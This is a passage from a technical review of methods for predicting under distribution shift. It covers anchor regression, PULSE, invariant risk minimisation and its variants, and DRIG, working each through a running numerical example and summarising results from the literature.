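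### Bicycle rentals and gene activity

They tested anchor regression on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They predicted the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, using each day as one level of the anchor. They divided the period into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then averaged the results over the five splits.

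Increasing γ reduced errors on the worst days and raised them slightly on the best ones, as the theory predicts. The 90% quantile of the daily squared error was lowest at a γ of about 2, where it was 10% lower than with least squares. The theoretical best value was 2.71. For the 5% quantile, the best γ was about 0.35, while the theory gives almost zero. The 10% gain is probably optimistic, because the best γ was chosen using the same held-out blocks.

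A second experiment used anchor regression to find gene-gene associations that recur in other tissues. It relies on anchor stability, which holds when the coefficients for γ = 0 and γ → ∞ agree. The coefficients are then the same for every γ, and the prediction error does not change under any shift in the directions of the training shifts. Under further conditions, including an anchor that acts on each covariate and no exact cancellations between causal paths, anchor stability also implies that there is no hidden confounding and that the coefficients are causal. In the running example, the two coefficients are 2.333 and 2, and this difference reveals the confounding.

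The data came from the Genotype-Tissue Expression project and covered 12,948 genes in 11,688 samples from 714 donors. Rothenhäusler and colleagues used the 13 tissues with more than 300 samples each. The anchors were the donor's sex, the measurement platform and estimated factors that summarise genetic background and unwanted variation. For each of 200 randomly chosen target genes, they ranked the other genes twice, once by the size of the lasso coefficient after adjusting for the anchors and once by the smallest size of the anchor regression coefficient over all γ between 0 and 1.

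They then counted how many of the top associations in one tissue were also at the top in another, for lists of up to 20 genes. The anchor ranking replicated better, but this is evidence about selecting variables and gives little evidence about prediction. The lasso explained an average of 37% of the variance on new samples from the same tissue, and its average R² in other tissues was slightly negative. Some of the estimated factors were also not true anchors, because they had been computed partly from the same gene measurements.

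### K-class estimators and PULSE

Econometricians had used the same formula since the 1950s for a different purpose. K-class estimators are a family, indexed by a number κ, that includes least squares at κ = 0 and two-stage least squares, the standard instrumental-variable estimator, at κ = 1. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, prove that for κ < 1 they coincide with anchor regression at

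γ = 1/(1 − κ),

so γ = 5 corresponds to κ = 0.8. The usual purpose of these estimators is to recover β*, which requires κ to approach 1 as the sample grows. The anchor theorem gives a reason to keep κ fixed below 1, since the estimator then minimises the worst-case error under bounded shifts. Jakobsen and Peters extend the guarantee to predictors that include some of the anchors among the covariates. It does not cover K-class estimators that choose κ from the data.

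Their own estimator, PULSE (p-uncorrelated least squares estimator), does choose κ from the data, and its target is the causal coefficient. Among all coefficients for which a test does not reject zero correlation between the anchors and the residual, PULSE selects the one with the smallest training error. With n observations and q anchor components, the test accepts β when

n × (projected squared error)/(total squared error)

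is at most a chosen quantile of the chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom, for instance the 95% quantile. The set of accepted coefficients can have an awkward, non-convex shape. But Jakobsen and Peters prove that the solution lies on the anchor regression path, so a binary search for the smallest γ ≥ 1 that passes the test finds it. If no coefficient passes, the method warns that the model may be wrong.

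The γ that PULSE selects depends on the amount of data. The running example with pooled centring shows this, assuming that sample averages equal their expectations. With up to about 500 observations in total, least squares passes the test at the 5% level, so PULSE returns the least-squares coefficient, 2.32. With 5,000 observations the test is stricter, and PULSE returns 2.11, which corresponds to a γ of about 52. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches 2. This behaviour suits an analyst who wants β*, but it does not match γ to the size of the shifts expected at test time.

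PULSE is most useful when instruments are weak, meaning that they move the covariates only slightly. Two-stage least squares is then unstable, as in the earlier simulations with small mean shifts. The test also accepts a wide range of coefficients, so PULSE stays close to least squares, which varies less from sample to sample. In simulations by Jakobsen and Peters, PULSE had smaller mean squared errors than two-stage least squares in several such settings. It also outperformed the Fuller estimator, a K-class method known to do well with weak instruments.

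### When the anchor is measured with noise

Sometimes the variable that drives the shifts is missing from the data. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) give the example of socioeconomic status, which affects both a patient's current health and later outcomes, varies between regions, and often goes unrecorded. They study what happens when the analyst replaces the anchor with a proxy, a linear function of the anchor plus independent noise.

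With one anchor and one proxy, let ρ be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor. Anchor regression with the proxy protects against shifts of up to

1 + (γ − 1)ρ

times the training second moment, instead of γ times. If half of the proxy's variance is noise, γ = 5 protects only up to a factor of 3. An analyst who knew ρ could compensate by setting γ to 9, but the distribution of X, Y and the proxy does not determine ρ. With several anchors even known noise causes difficulty, because it can shrink the robustness set more in some directions than in others. A γ large enough for the noisiest direction then gives too much protection elsewhere.

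A second proxy W₂ with independent noise solves the problem. For a single proxy W₁, the penalised term is E[rW₁ᵀ]E[W₁W₁ᵀ]⁻¹E[W₁r], and the noise inflates the matrix in the middle. Oberst and colleagues replace this term with

E[rW₁ᵀ]E[W₂W₁ᵀ]⁻¹E[W₂r].

The two noises are independent, so neither contributes to E[W₂W₁ᵀ], and using both proxies recovers the full original robustness set. Each proxy must have as many components as the anchor and respond to every direction in which the anchor varies. Two proxies that measure different components of the anchor don't meet this condition.

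One proxy is enough in the limit γ → ∞ if it reflects every direction of the anchor. The residual is then uncorrelated with the proxy exactly when it is uncorrelated with the anchor, so noise in the proxy affects only protection against bounded shifts.

### Responses that are not normal

Squared error suits neither ordered categories nor censored responses, where the data give only a bound on the true value. Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, replace it with a likelihood. Their models have the form

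P(Y ≤ y | X = x) = F(h(y) − βᵀx),

where F is a fixed distribution function, such as the normal or logistic, and h is an increasing function estimated from the data. The ordinary residual gives way to a score residual, the derivative of an observation's log-likelihood with respect to an extra intercept, evaluated at zero. The method minimises the average negative log-likelihood plus (γ − 1)/2 times the average squared projection of the score residuals on the anchors. For a linear model with normal errors of constant variance, this is equivalent to ordinary anchor regression.

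The guarantees are weaker in the general case. As γ → ∞, the mean of the score residual stays the same under interventions on the anchor if this mean depends linearly on the anchor in the training data, but the rest of the residual's distribution may change. The method also does not generally recover the causal coefficient, even if the anchors are valid instruments. The theorem that equates the penalised objective with a worst-case error has no counterpart here, so the evidence for robustness comes from experiments.

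Kook and colleagues predicted house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, with the town as the anchor. They held out one town at a time and fitted the model to the other 91. The penalty improved the likelihood up to a point in Beacon Hill, Back Bay and North End, which were the hardest places to predict, but it made predictions worse in most other towns. Strong penalties shrank all coefficients towards zero, which Kook and colleagues take as a sign that the town may be a weak instrument.

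They also simulated responses in ordered categories, with anchors that were valid instruments. The estimated coefficient was biased, as expected. The penalty improved predictions when the test shift was large compared with the training shifts, but made them worse when it was no larger.

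## Invariant risk minimisation and its limits under additive shift (2019 to 2026)

The methods so far look for a stable relation between the response and the recorded covariates. This suits images poorly, because their covariates are pixels and no single pixel causes the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning suitable covariates from the data. Its method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation Φ, a function that turns X into features on which a single predictor is optimal in every training environment. IRM needs environment labels but no reference environment. It aims to protect against shifts of any size, so it has no counterpart to the strength parameter γ.

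### The two-level problem and the gradient penalty

Let R_e(f) be the expected error of a predictor f in environment e, and let w be the rule that turns features into a prediction. IRM chooses Φ and w to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ),

subject to w minimising R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all rules w̄, in every training environment e.

The constraint is solution invariance. The problem has two levels because checking a candidate Φ means solving a separate minimisation in each environment.

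The practical version, IRMv1, simplifies this in two steps. If w only multiplies a single feature by a number, then doubling Φ and halving w gives the same predictions, so one can fix w at 1 and let Φ(x) be the prediction itself. For a convex loss, w = 1 is optimal exactly when the derivative of the error with respect to w is zero there. IRMv1 turns this condition into a penalty with weight λ:

minimise Σ_e { R_e(Φ) + λ [∂R_e(wΦ)/∂w at w = 1]² }.

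For squared error, the derivative is 2E[Φ(X_e)(Φ(X_e) − Y_e)]. It is zero when multiplying all predictions by a common factor would not reduce the error in environment e.

For a linear predictor Φ(x) = vᵀx, the invariance condition becomes vᵀ∇R_e(v) = 0 in each environment e. This requires the gradient ∇R_e(v) to be perpendicular to v, but not necessarily zero. The zero predictor always satisfies the condition. With squared error, the solutions for each environment form an ellipsoid through the origin. The intersection of several ellipsoids can consist of separate pieces, so the result can depend on where the optimisation starts.

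### What the linear guarantee requires

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for data in which Y is a linear function of latent variables Z₁ plus noise independent of Z₁. Other latent variables Z₂ may depend on both Z₁ and the noise, in ways that vary between environments. The analyst observes only a linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂, and some linear map recovers Z₁ from this mixture.

With d covariates and a linear representation Φ of rank r, the guarantee requires more than d − r + d/r training environments in "linear general position". Environments are in this position if their error gradients together span more than d − r dimensions at every linear predictor other than the causal one. A predictor built on Φ can be optimal in every environment only if Φ maps all of those gradients to zero, since otherwise some feature could still reduce the error. A representation of rank r maps only d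 − r dimensions to zero, so only the causal predictor can be optimal in every training environment, and it is invariant in new environments too.

With ten covariates, a representation of rank 5 needs more than 7 environments, and one of rank 1 needs more than 19. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They have no corresponding theorem for nonlinear representations.

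In the additive-shift model, the gradient at β* + u is

2[(M_e + Σ_η)u − Σ_ηξ], with M_e = E[A_eA_eᵀ].

If no environment shifts the covariates along u, so that M_e u = 0 for every e, this vector is the same in all environments and spans at most one dimension. The condition then fails for any representation that discards information, so the guarantee holds only if the training shifts cover every direction.

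### Coloured digits

The best-known experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled each image by whether its digit was 5 or higher, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images.

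Ordinary training on the pooled data, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% in the test environment, because the network relied on colour. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in test. A network given only grey images reached 73.5% and 73.0%, and the expected accuracy of any predictor that ignores colour is at most 75%.

The comparison favoured IRMv1, however, because Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment to choose its settings but not ERM's, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* When Kamath and colleagues drew settings at random for both methods, IRMv1 still had clearly lower test errors. But if they had chosen among the trained networks by training objective alone, they would have picked one that did worse than always predicting zero.

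Arjovsky and colleagues also simulated linear data with ten causes and ten effects of Y, using 1,000 observations from each of three training environments. In all eight designs, IRMv1 estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction. Some designs included a hidden confounder, so IRM can improve on least squares under confounding, but it does not necessarily find β*.

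### Two cases of additive shift

Flipping a colour is not an additive shift. To see what IRM does under additive shifts, first take a case without hidden confounding. Let X₁ cause Y and let Y cause X₂:

Y = 2X₁ + ξ, X₂ = Y + ε + A_e,

where X₁, ξ and ε are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The shift is zero in the reference and has second moment 1.25 in the second environment, as in the running example, but it now acts only on X₂. Least squares on both covariates gives the coefficients (1, 0.5) in the reference and (1.38, 0.31) in the second environment.

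For a prediction v₁X₁ + v₂X₂, the only moment in IRM's condition that differs between the environments is E[X₂²]. Subtracting one environment's condition from the other's leaves 1.25v₂² = 0, so v₂ must be zero. The remaining condition allows v₁ = 2 or v₁ = 0, and v₁ = 2 has the smaller error. IRM therefore keeps X₁ and drops X₂, as intended. Its error is 1 however far X₂ shifts at test time. Pooled least squares has an error of 0.53 + 0.145m when the shift in X₂ has second moment m, so it does worse than IRM once m exceeds 3.25.

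In the confounded running example, with one covariate and β* = 2, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty at a coefficient β is 2β(β − 2.5) in the reference environment and 2β(2.25β − 5) in the second. The first is zero at 0 and 2.5, and the second at 0 and 2.222. The nonzero roots are the least-squares coefficients of the two environments. Because they differ, only β = 0 makes both derivatives zero, so the exact version of IRM returns the zero predictor, whose error is 7 in the reference environment and 12 in the second.

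With a finite penalty, the result depends on λ and the starting point. One local minimum of the IRMv1 objective starts at the pooled least-squares coefficient of 2.31 when λ = 0 and moves to 2.26 as λ grows, a value between the two least-squares coefficients. A second local minimum appears near zero and has the lower objective value once λ exceeds about 13, but neither minimum approaches 2.

Yet β* has the property that the causal Dantzig relies on. At β = 2, the derivative of the expected error with respect to β is −1 in both environments. Raising β slightly above 2 exploits the confounding and at first reduces the error at the same rate in both. Shen and colleagues use the term "gradient invariance" for a version of this equality in which the average gradient must equal the gradient in the environment with the smallest error. The causal coefficient can satisfy it under hidden confounding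 and even under some interventions on Y.

In general, the gradient at β* is −2Σ_ηξ in every environment, while IRM's condition holds at β* only if

β*ᵀΣ_ηξ = 0.

This explains why the two cases differ. In the first, ξ is correlated only with X₂, whose causal coefficient is zero, so the product is zero. In the second, the covariate that causes Y is confounded, and the product is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Collecting more environments would not help, because β* fails the condition in each of them.

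### Risk extrapolation

One can also compare the errors instead of their gradients. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, argue that differences in error between training environments indicate how much the error would grow if the same shifts became larger. Their method, REx, trains a model to have small and similar errors across these environments, even if this raises the error in the easiest one. The variant V-REx minimises the sum of the errors plus a multiple of their variance.

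If the reference is unshifted and only covariates shift, the error of β* + u in environment e exceeds its error in the reference by uᵀM_e u. This difference is zero exactly when M_e u = 0, which is also the condition for equal gradients. In the running example, the difference is 1.25u², so the errors are equal only at β* = 2. The V-REx estimate approaches 2 slowly as the penalty weight increases, because the penalty grows with the fourth power of u. Minimising the average error plus a variance penalty with a weight of 1,000 still gives an estimate of 2.08.

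The minimax variant, MM-REx, provides protection against shifts of bounded size. It minimises the largest weighted sum of the training errors, where the weights sum to one but may be as low as −c. With c = 0, this is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the worst training error and gives 2.22 in the running example. With c > 0, the worst case in the running example is

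R_0 + (1 + c)(R_1 − R_0),

which is the robust risk for M = 1.25(1 + c). Setting c = 1 gives M = 2.5 and a coefficient of 2.14. Negative weights thus extend protection beyond the shifts seen in training.

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, object that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification. They replace the variance in the penalty with its square root, which matters considerably under additive shift. In the running example, the standard deviation of the two errors is 0.625u², so adding κ times this to the average error gives the robust risk for M = 0.625(1 + κ). The penalty weight κ corresponds directly to a strength parameter, γ = 1 + κ.

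When no environment is the least shifted, a predictor can have equal errors across environments without being robust to larger shifts. Suppose two covariates have uncorrelated noise of variance 1, and each has covariance 0.5 with ξ, which also has variance 1. One environment shifts the first covariate with second moment 1, and the other shifts the second covariate by the same amount. Pooled least squares exceeds the causal coefficient by 1/3 on each covariate and has an error of 0.67 in both environments. REx therefore leaves this predictor unchanged, although its error grows without bound under larger shifts of either covariate. The gradients of the error in the two environments differ at this predictor and are equal only at β*.

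REx also fails when the noise in Y varies between environments. If the reference in the running example had extra response noise of variance 0.3125, independent of everything else, the errors would be equal at coefficients of 1.5 and 2.5. The error is smaller at 2.5, so REx would return that value, which is the least-squares coefficient for the reference. The gradients would not change, because independent noise in Y is uncorrelated with X. A fixed increase of 1 in Y in the second environment, however, would make both REx and the causal Dantzig return the wrong coefficient, 2.4, where the difference in errors is smallest, though not zero.

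Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx does not separate poor fit from inherent noise, and that IRM has the advantage when some environments are noisier than others. They claim that REx has the advantage under covariate shift in the narrow sense, where the distribution of Y given X stays fixed. In that case IRM has nothing to correct, while REx can improve a limited-capacity model's fit to rarely seen inputs.

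### Matching gradients in neural networks

Fish, the method of *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), adds a reward for a large inner product between the gradients of different environments, taken with respect to all of a neural network's weights. On one synthetic and five real datasets, the cosine of the angle between these gradients was always higher at convergence under Fish than under ordinary training. This confirms that Fish aligns gradients, but it is not evidence of lower error after a shift.

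The inner product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as their directions. In the running example, minimising the average error minus κ times the product of the two gradients gives 2.24 for κ = 0.1, exactly 2 for κ = 0.154 and 1.45 for κ = 0.17. Above κ = 0.181, the objective has no minimum. Rewarding alignment is therefore not the same as requiring equality, and no value of κ corresponds to a fixed shift size.

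*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) compares Fish with AND-mask, which sets a component of the gradient to zero whenever its sign differs between environments. In the running example, the two gradients have opposite signs between 2.22 and 2.5, so training would stop at 2.22 if it started from zero and at 2.5 if it started above 2.5.

Earlier methods matched the average gradient across environments, but averaging hides differences between individual observations. *Fishr* (2021) computes the gradient for each observation, takes the variance of each gradient component within an environment, and penalises differences in these variances between environments. At β* in the running example, the gradient variance is 5 in the reference environment and 10 in the second, because the shift spreads out X and therefore also the product of X and the residual. No coefficient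 makes the two variances equal, and a coefficient of 2.16 minimises their difference.

The table shows the coefficient each method gives in the running example when its penalty is very strong, and the resulting error under test shifts with second moment m. For IRMv1, the coefficient is the local minimum nearest to the least-squares solution.

| Method | What it compares between environments | Coefficient | Error at m = 0 | Error at m = 5 |
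|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, exact constraint | Best predictor on the features | 0 | 7.00 | 27.00 |
| IRMv1 | Derivative with respect to scale | 2.26 | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| Fishr | Variance of individual gradients | 2.16 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| V-REx | Expected error | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causal Dantzig | Average gradient | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Fishr does well here, but its coefficient depends on the variances and fourth moments of this example, and no robustness set corresponds to it.

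### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for settings in which the causes are unconfounded. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can fail even in those settings. In their model, a label y of +1 or −1 generates invariant features with mean yμ_c and environmental features with mean yμ_e. Only the distribution of the environmental features varies between environments. The learner observes an invertible function of all the features and has unlimited data.

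Suppose this function is linear and there are d_e environmental features. With more than d_e training environments, and barring degenerate cases, every nonzero linear predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the environmental features. If there are d_e or fewer environments and the means are linearly independent, the solution with the smallest error uses the environmental features.

The misleading feature in the proof is a direction p in which pᵀμ_e is the same multiple of the noise variance in every training environment. This condition gives one linear equation per environment, so a solution exists as long as there are no more environments than features. For example, suppose two environments have means (1, 0) and (0, 1) and noise variance 1. The sum of the two features then has the same relation to the label in both environments, so it satisfies IRM's invariance constraint. In a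 test environment with mean (−1, −1), the relation reverses. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor based only on environmental features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

This count does not carry over directly to additive shift. In their model, the environment changes how strongly each feature depends on the label, whereas an additive shift is independent of the label. In the first case above, X₂ could have any number of components, and subtracting one environment's condition from the other's would give v₂ᵀMv₂ = 0, where M is the second moment of the shift. If the shift varies in every direction, this forces v₂ = 0, so two environments suffice. With fixed shifts, each new environment adds only one direction, so the number of environments needed again grows with the number of features. The two-environment result also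 no longer holds if the shifts move the direct causes of Y, because the condition then has other solutions.

For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the best invariant predictor on nearly all training data but switches to the features that ERM uses outside balls around the training environments' means. Its IRMv1 penalty shrinks exponentially with d_e, because almost no training data lie outside the balls. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM on nearly all data. If the correlations reverse strongly enough there, it misclassifies more than 97% of cases. This shows that the objective allows such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so the representation can memorise them.

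### Weaknesses of the scalar penalty

Kamath and colleagues found a failure of IRMv1 that adding environments does not fix. IRMv1 checks only one number per environment, the average of Φ(X)(Φ(X) − Y). Full solution invariance requires the expected response given Φ(X) = z to be the same in all environments for every value z. Errors at different values of z can cancel in the average, so some predictors satisfy the scalar condition without being invariant.

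The example reduces the coloured digits to two binary inputs. The digit differs from the label in 10% of cases in every environment. The colour differs from the label in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments, and in 90% of cases in the test environment. The table gives half the expected squared error.

| Predictor | Training, 20% | Training, 25% | Test, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
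| IRM, full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, scalar constraint | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The scalar version relies on colour even more than ERM does. The predictor it learns stays the same however many training environments are added in which colour disagrees with the label in less than 28% of cases. With neural networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 no longer outperformed ERM but did about as well.

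The running example has the same weakness if the predictor may include an intercept. Among the linear predictors that then satisfy the scalar condition in both training environments, 2.30x − 0.67 has the lowest average error. Its errors are 1.24 and 1.15, so it is worse than β* in both environments, and it is also worse under large shifts.

Even with the full constraint, IRM can select the worse predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two invariant predictors. One has an error of 0.47 everywhere, and the other has an error of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in all training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, which has the larger worst-case error because θ is positive in other environments.

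Sampling noise is a further problem because relations that are identical in the population are never exactly identical in samples. In the unconfounded version of the running example, two samples might give slopes of 2.01 and 1.98, and only the zero predictor would again satisfy the exact constraint. When Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities in three two-bit environments by at most 0.005, the scalar version's solution changed from a good invariant predictor to the zero predictor. A moderate λ makes the method less sensitive to such noise, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ.

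### The case for IRM and the benchmark evidence

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) addresses the sampling problem by allowing the average squared derivative to reach a tolerance ε. If the distribution of Y given X is the same in every environment, ERM and IRM approach the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. If some covariates are effects of Y, or share a hidden cause with it, ERM remains biased at any sample size. For linear and polynomial models, IRM comes within order √ε of the desired predictor with a sample size of order 1/ε². The number of environments must also grow with the number of covariates, and faster for polynomials of higher degree.

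They tested this on four versions of the coloured digits. IRM did much better than ERM on the three in which colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. On the fourth, where biased selection of the images produced the correlation between colour and label, neither method had a clear advantage.

These results cover confounders but are consistent with the running example, because Ahuja and colleagues assume that some representation has the same relation to Y in every environment. In their examples, the confounder affects only a covariate that the representation can drop, such as the background colour. If the confounder affects the cause of Y, dropping that covariate leaves nothing to predict Y from.

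Results on real images were less favourable to IRM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), by two of IRM's four inventors, compares nine algorithms on seven datasets under three rules for choosing settings. Carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the specialised methods on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because the test environment is unavailable when one has to choose them.

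The benchmark provides little evidence about additive shift with confounding, and it may also understate how much invariance helps in other settings. Arjovsky and colleagues had argued that ERM should do well when people label images by looking at them, because the relation from image to label is then often stable. They expected invariance to help more in problems such as predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray, where the label does not come from the image.

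### Few environments and large models

Later work looks for the cause of these disappointing results in the penalty itself. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove that a low training error alone makes the IRMv1 penalty small. If the errors in the training environments sum to at most δ, the squared derivative of each error with respect to w is at most 2Lδ, where L bounds how fast the derivative changes. This is because an error can't be negative, and a steep slope where the error is nearly zero would soon take it below zero.

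A large network that fits its training labels almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, even if it relies on colour. Similar environments make this more likely, because the same spurious feature then works in all of them. The theorem matters less for noisy regression. In the second environment of the running example, the bound at β = 2.5 is about 102, while the squared derivative is 9.8.

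Yoshida and Slavakis propose squaring the derivative for each observation before averaging. The resulting penalty is never smaller than the original and is linear in the distribution of the data, so one can extrapolate it across environments as MM-REx does with errors. In their experiments on simulated data and four image datasets, this method outperformed other variants of IRM. But when Y is noisy, the new penalty is not zero at the correct predictor. In the unconfounded running example, the penalty at β* = 2 is 16 in the reference environment and 36 in the second, and it is zero only for the zero predictor.

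Models sometimes make the opposite error and discard features whose relation to the label is stable. *DivIL* (2025) describes this "over-invariance" as the result of a strong penalty and too few diverse environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, lists collapse to uninformative features among the ways invariance methods fail, along with uninformative environment labels and poor optimisation. The zero predictor in the running example is an extreme case of this collapse.

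Some recent methods construct environments instead of relying on those already available. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) constructs groups of reasoning problems with the same logical structure and uses them as environments for gradient alignment, because ordinary reasoning datasets are not divided this way.

Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, use pairs of inputs that should receive the same prediction, such as one bird photographed against two backgrounds. They compute the differences between the paired feature vectors, find the directions in which these differences are largest, and remove those directions before fitting any predictor. On variants of the coloured digits and of a bird dataset, this raised the average accuracy of all eight training objectives they tried, including ERM. The pairs must differ only in ways that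 leave the response unchanged. In the running example, shifting X changes Y by twice the shift, so pairing a shifted observation with an unshifted one would remove the only useful covariate.

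## Distributional robustness via invariant gradients (2022 to 2026)

Anchor regression lets the analyst choose how large a shift to guard against by setting γ, but γ multiplies only the means of the training shifts. The causal Dantzig uses the full second moments of these shifts, but it estimates β* and so guards against shifts of any size. Causal regularisation and distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG) use full second moments and let the analyst choose how large a shift to guard against.

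### Causal regularisation

Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, treat the choice of predictor as a trade-off between the low training error of least squares and the stronger guarantees of a causal model outside the training data. Their estimators range between the two. Increasing the regularisation makes the error more stable but raises the training error. Kania and Wit prove that the added stability implies guarantees for new data. They also bound the error in finite samples and prove that cross-validation is enough to attain these bounds.

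The original setting, as Berarducci and colleagues describe it, has a linear model, an unshifted reference and one shifted environment. With equal weights, one can express the trade-off in terms of the environments' errors R_e as minimising

(R_0(β) + R_1(β))/2 + (λ/2)(R_1(β) − R_0(β)).

The difference between the two errors measures how much the shift increases the predictor's error. In the running example it is 1.25(β − 2)², which is zero at β = 2. The solution is the pooled least-squares coefficient, 2.31, when λ = 0, and moves towards 2 as λ grows.

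Kennerberg and Wit extended the method to several environments in 2023, about when Shen and colleagues proposed DRIG. Shen and colleagues describe the two methods as similar, but DRIG allows interventions on the response and on hidden variables, which Kennerberg and Wit exclude.

### The DRIG objective

DRIG minimises the error in the reference environment plus γ times the weighted excess error of all environments:

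R_0(β) + γ Σ_e w_e (R_e(β) − R_0(β)).

In the general definition, the smallest training error replaces R_0. The two versions agree if the reference has the smallest error for every β, which we assume until the next section.

For the running example, let u = β − 2. The reference error is u² − u + 1 and the excess error in the second environment is 1.25u². With equal weights and γ = 5, the objective is

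u² − u + 1 + 5 × 0.5 × 1.25u² = 4.125u² − u + 1,

which is smallest at u = 0.121. DRIG therefore gives a coefficient of 2.12.

An analyst doesn't know u, but can compute the same answer from the data. Let G_e = E[X_eX_eᵀ] and Z_e = E[X_eY_e]. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

β_γ = [G_0 + γ Σ_e w_e(G_e − G_0)]⁻¹ [Z_0 + γ Σ_e w_e(Z_e − Z_0)].

In the running example, this is (2.5 + 5 × 1.25)/(1 + 5 × 0.625) = 8.75/4.125 ≈ 2.12. The formula is the least-squares formula with second moments extrapolated beyond those of the training data.

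### Deriving the robustness set

DRIG's guarantee also covers shifts in the response, so stating it requires broader notation. Let ε_e be the vector of the p + 1 noise terms in environment e, one for each covariate's equation and one for the response's. This vector includes any shifts and the effects of hidden variables. Let S_e = E[ε_eε_eᵀ] be its second moment. A test environment has the same structural coefficients but its own noise vector v.

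Because the system is linear, the residual is a linear function of the noise:

Y_e − βᵀX_e = c_βᵀε_e.

The vector c_β depends on β and on the structural coefficients, which are the same in every environment. The expected squared error is therefore R_e(β) = c_βᵀS_e c_β, and substituting this into the DRIG objective gives

c_βᵀ [S_0 + γ Σ_e w_e(S_e − S_0)] c_β.

In the test environment, the error is c_βᵀE[vvᵀ]c_β. By the definition of the matrix order, the largest value this can take when E[vvᵀ] ⪯ K is c_βᵀKc_β. The DRIG objective is therefore exactly the robust risk over all test environments with

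E[vvᵀ] ⪯ S_0 + γ Σ_e w_e(S_e − S_0).

As in anchor regression, the equality holds for every β. If a test environment's second moment equals the bound, DRIG is the best linear predictor for that environment.

In the running example with γ = 5, the bound allows the second moment of the covariate noise to rise from 1 to 4.125, while the variance of the response noise stays at 1 and the covariance at 0.5. DRIG thus protects against covariate shifts with a second moment of up to M = 3.125, which is 2.5 times that of the shift in the second environment.

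The proof uses only second moments, so it also holds when the environments do not differ by an independent added shift. Suppose the second environment doubles every noise term, so that S_1 = 4S_0. Least squares then gives 2.5 in both environments, and DRIG gives 2.5 for every γ. This is 0.5 above β* = 2, but it is the best coefficient in any test environment that scales every noise term by the same factor.

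### From γ = 0 to infinity

The objective is the reference error alone when γ = 0 and the pooled error when γ = 1. Values of γ above 1 extrapolate beyond the training data.

As γ → ∞, the solution has to minimise the excess error Σ_e w_e(R_e − R_0). The gradient of this sum is zero when

Σ_e w_e∇R_e(β) = ∇R_0(β),

which is the gradient invariance that gives the method its name. If several coefficients satisfy it, Shen and colleagues prove that the limit is the one with the smallest reference error. With two environments, the condition is the equation that defines the causal Dantzig. With more than two it is weaker than full equality of the gradients.

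The objective is easy to minimise. One can write it as

γ Σ_e w_eR_e(β) − (γ − 1) min_e R_e(β).

When the reference always has the smallest error, this is a quadratic with a positive semidefinite matrix for every γ ≥ 0. When the environment with the smallest error changes with β and γ ≥ 1, the last term equals γ − 1 times the largest of the −R_e, so the objective is the maximum of several quadratics. Shen and colleagues prove that it is convex under a condition that makes each quadratic convex. For γ < 1, the smallest error enters with a positive sign, and a minimum of quadratics is generally not convex.

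For normal noise and large enough samples, the distance between the estimated and the population coefficient is at most a constant times √(p/n_min), where n_min is the size of the smallest environment. The corresponding bound for the estimated worst-case error has an extra factor of γ. Both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − k exp(−p/2), where k is the number of environments, so they are informative only when there are enough covariates. In the running example, with k = 2 and p = 1, this lower limit on the probability is negative.

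A larger γ makes the estimates less precise in that setting. With 100 observations per environment, a direct calculation gives a large-sample standard error of 0.05 for pooled least squares, 0.10 for DRIG with γ = 5 and 0.15 for the causal Dantzig. The extrapolated moments depend on the difference between the two environments' sample averages, and a larger γ magnifies the noise in that difference.

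### Why variance shifts protect more directions

For shifts in the covariates alone, with an unshifted reference, DRIG's bound on the second moment of the test shift is

M = γ Σ_e w_e(Cov(A_e) + μ_eμ_eᵀ),

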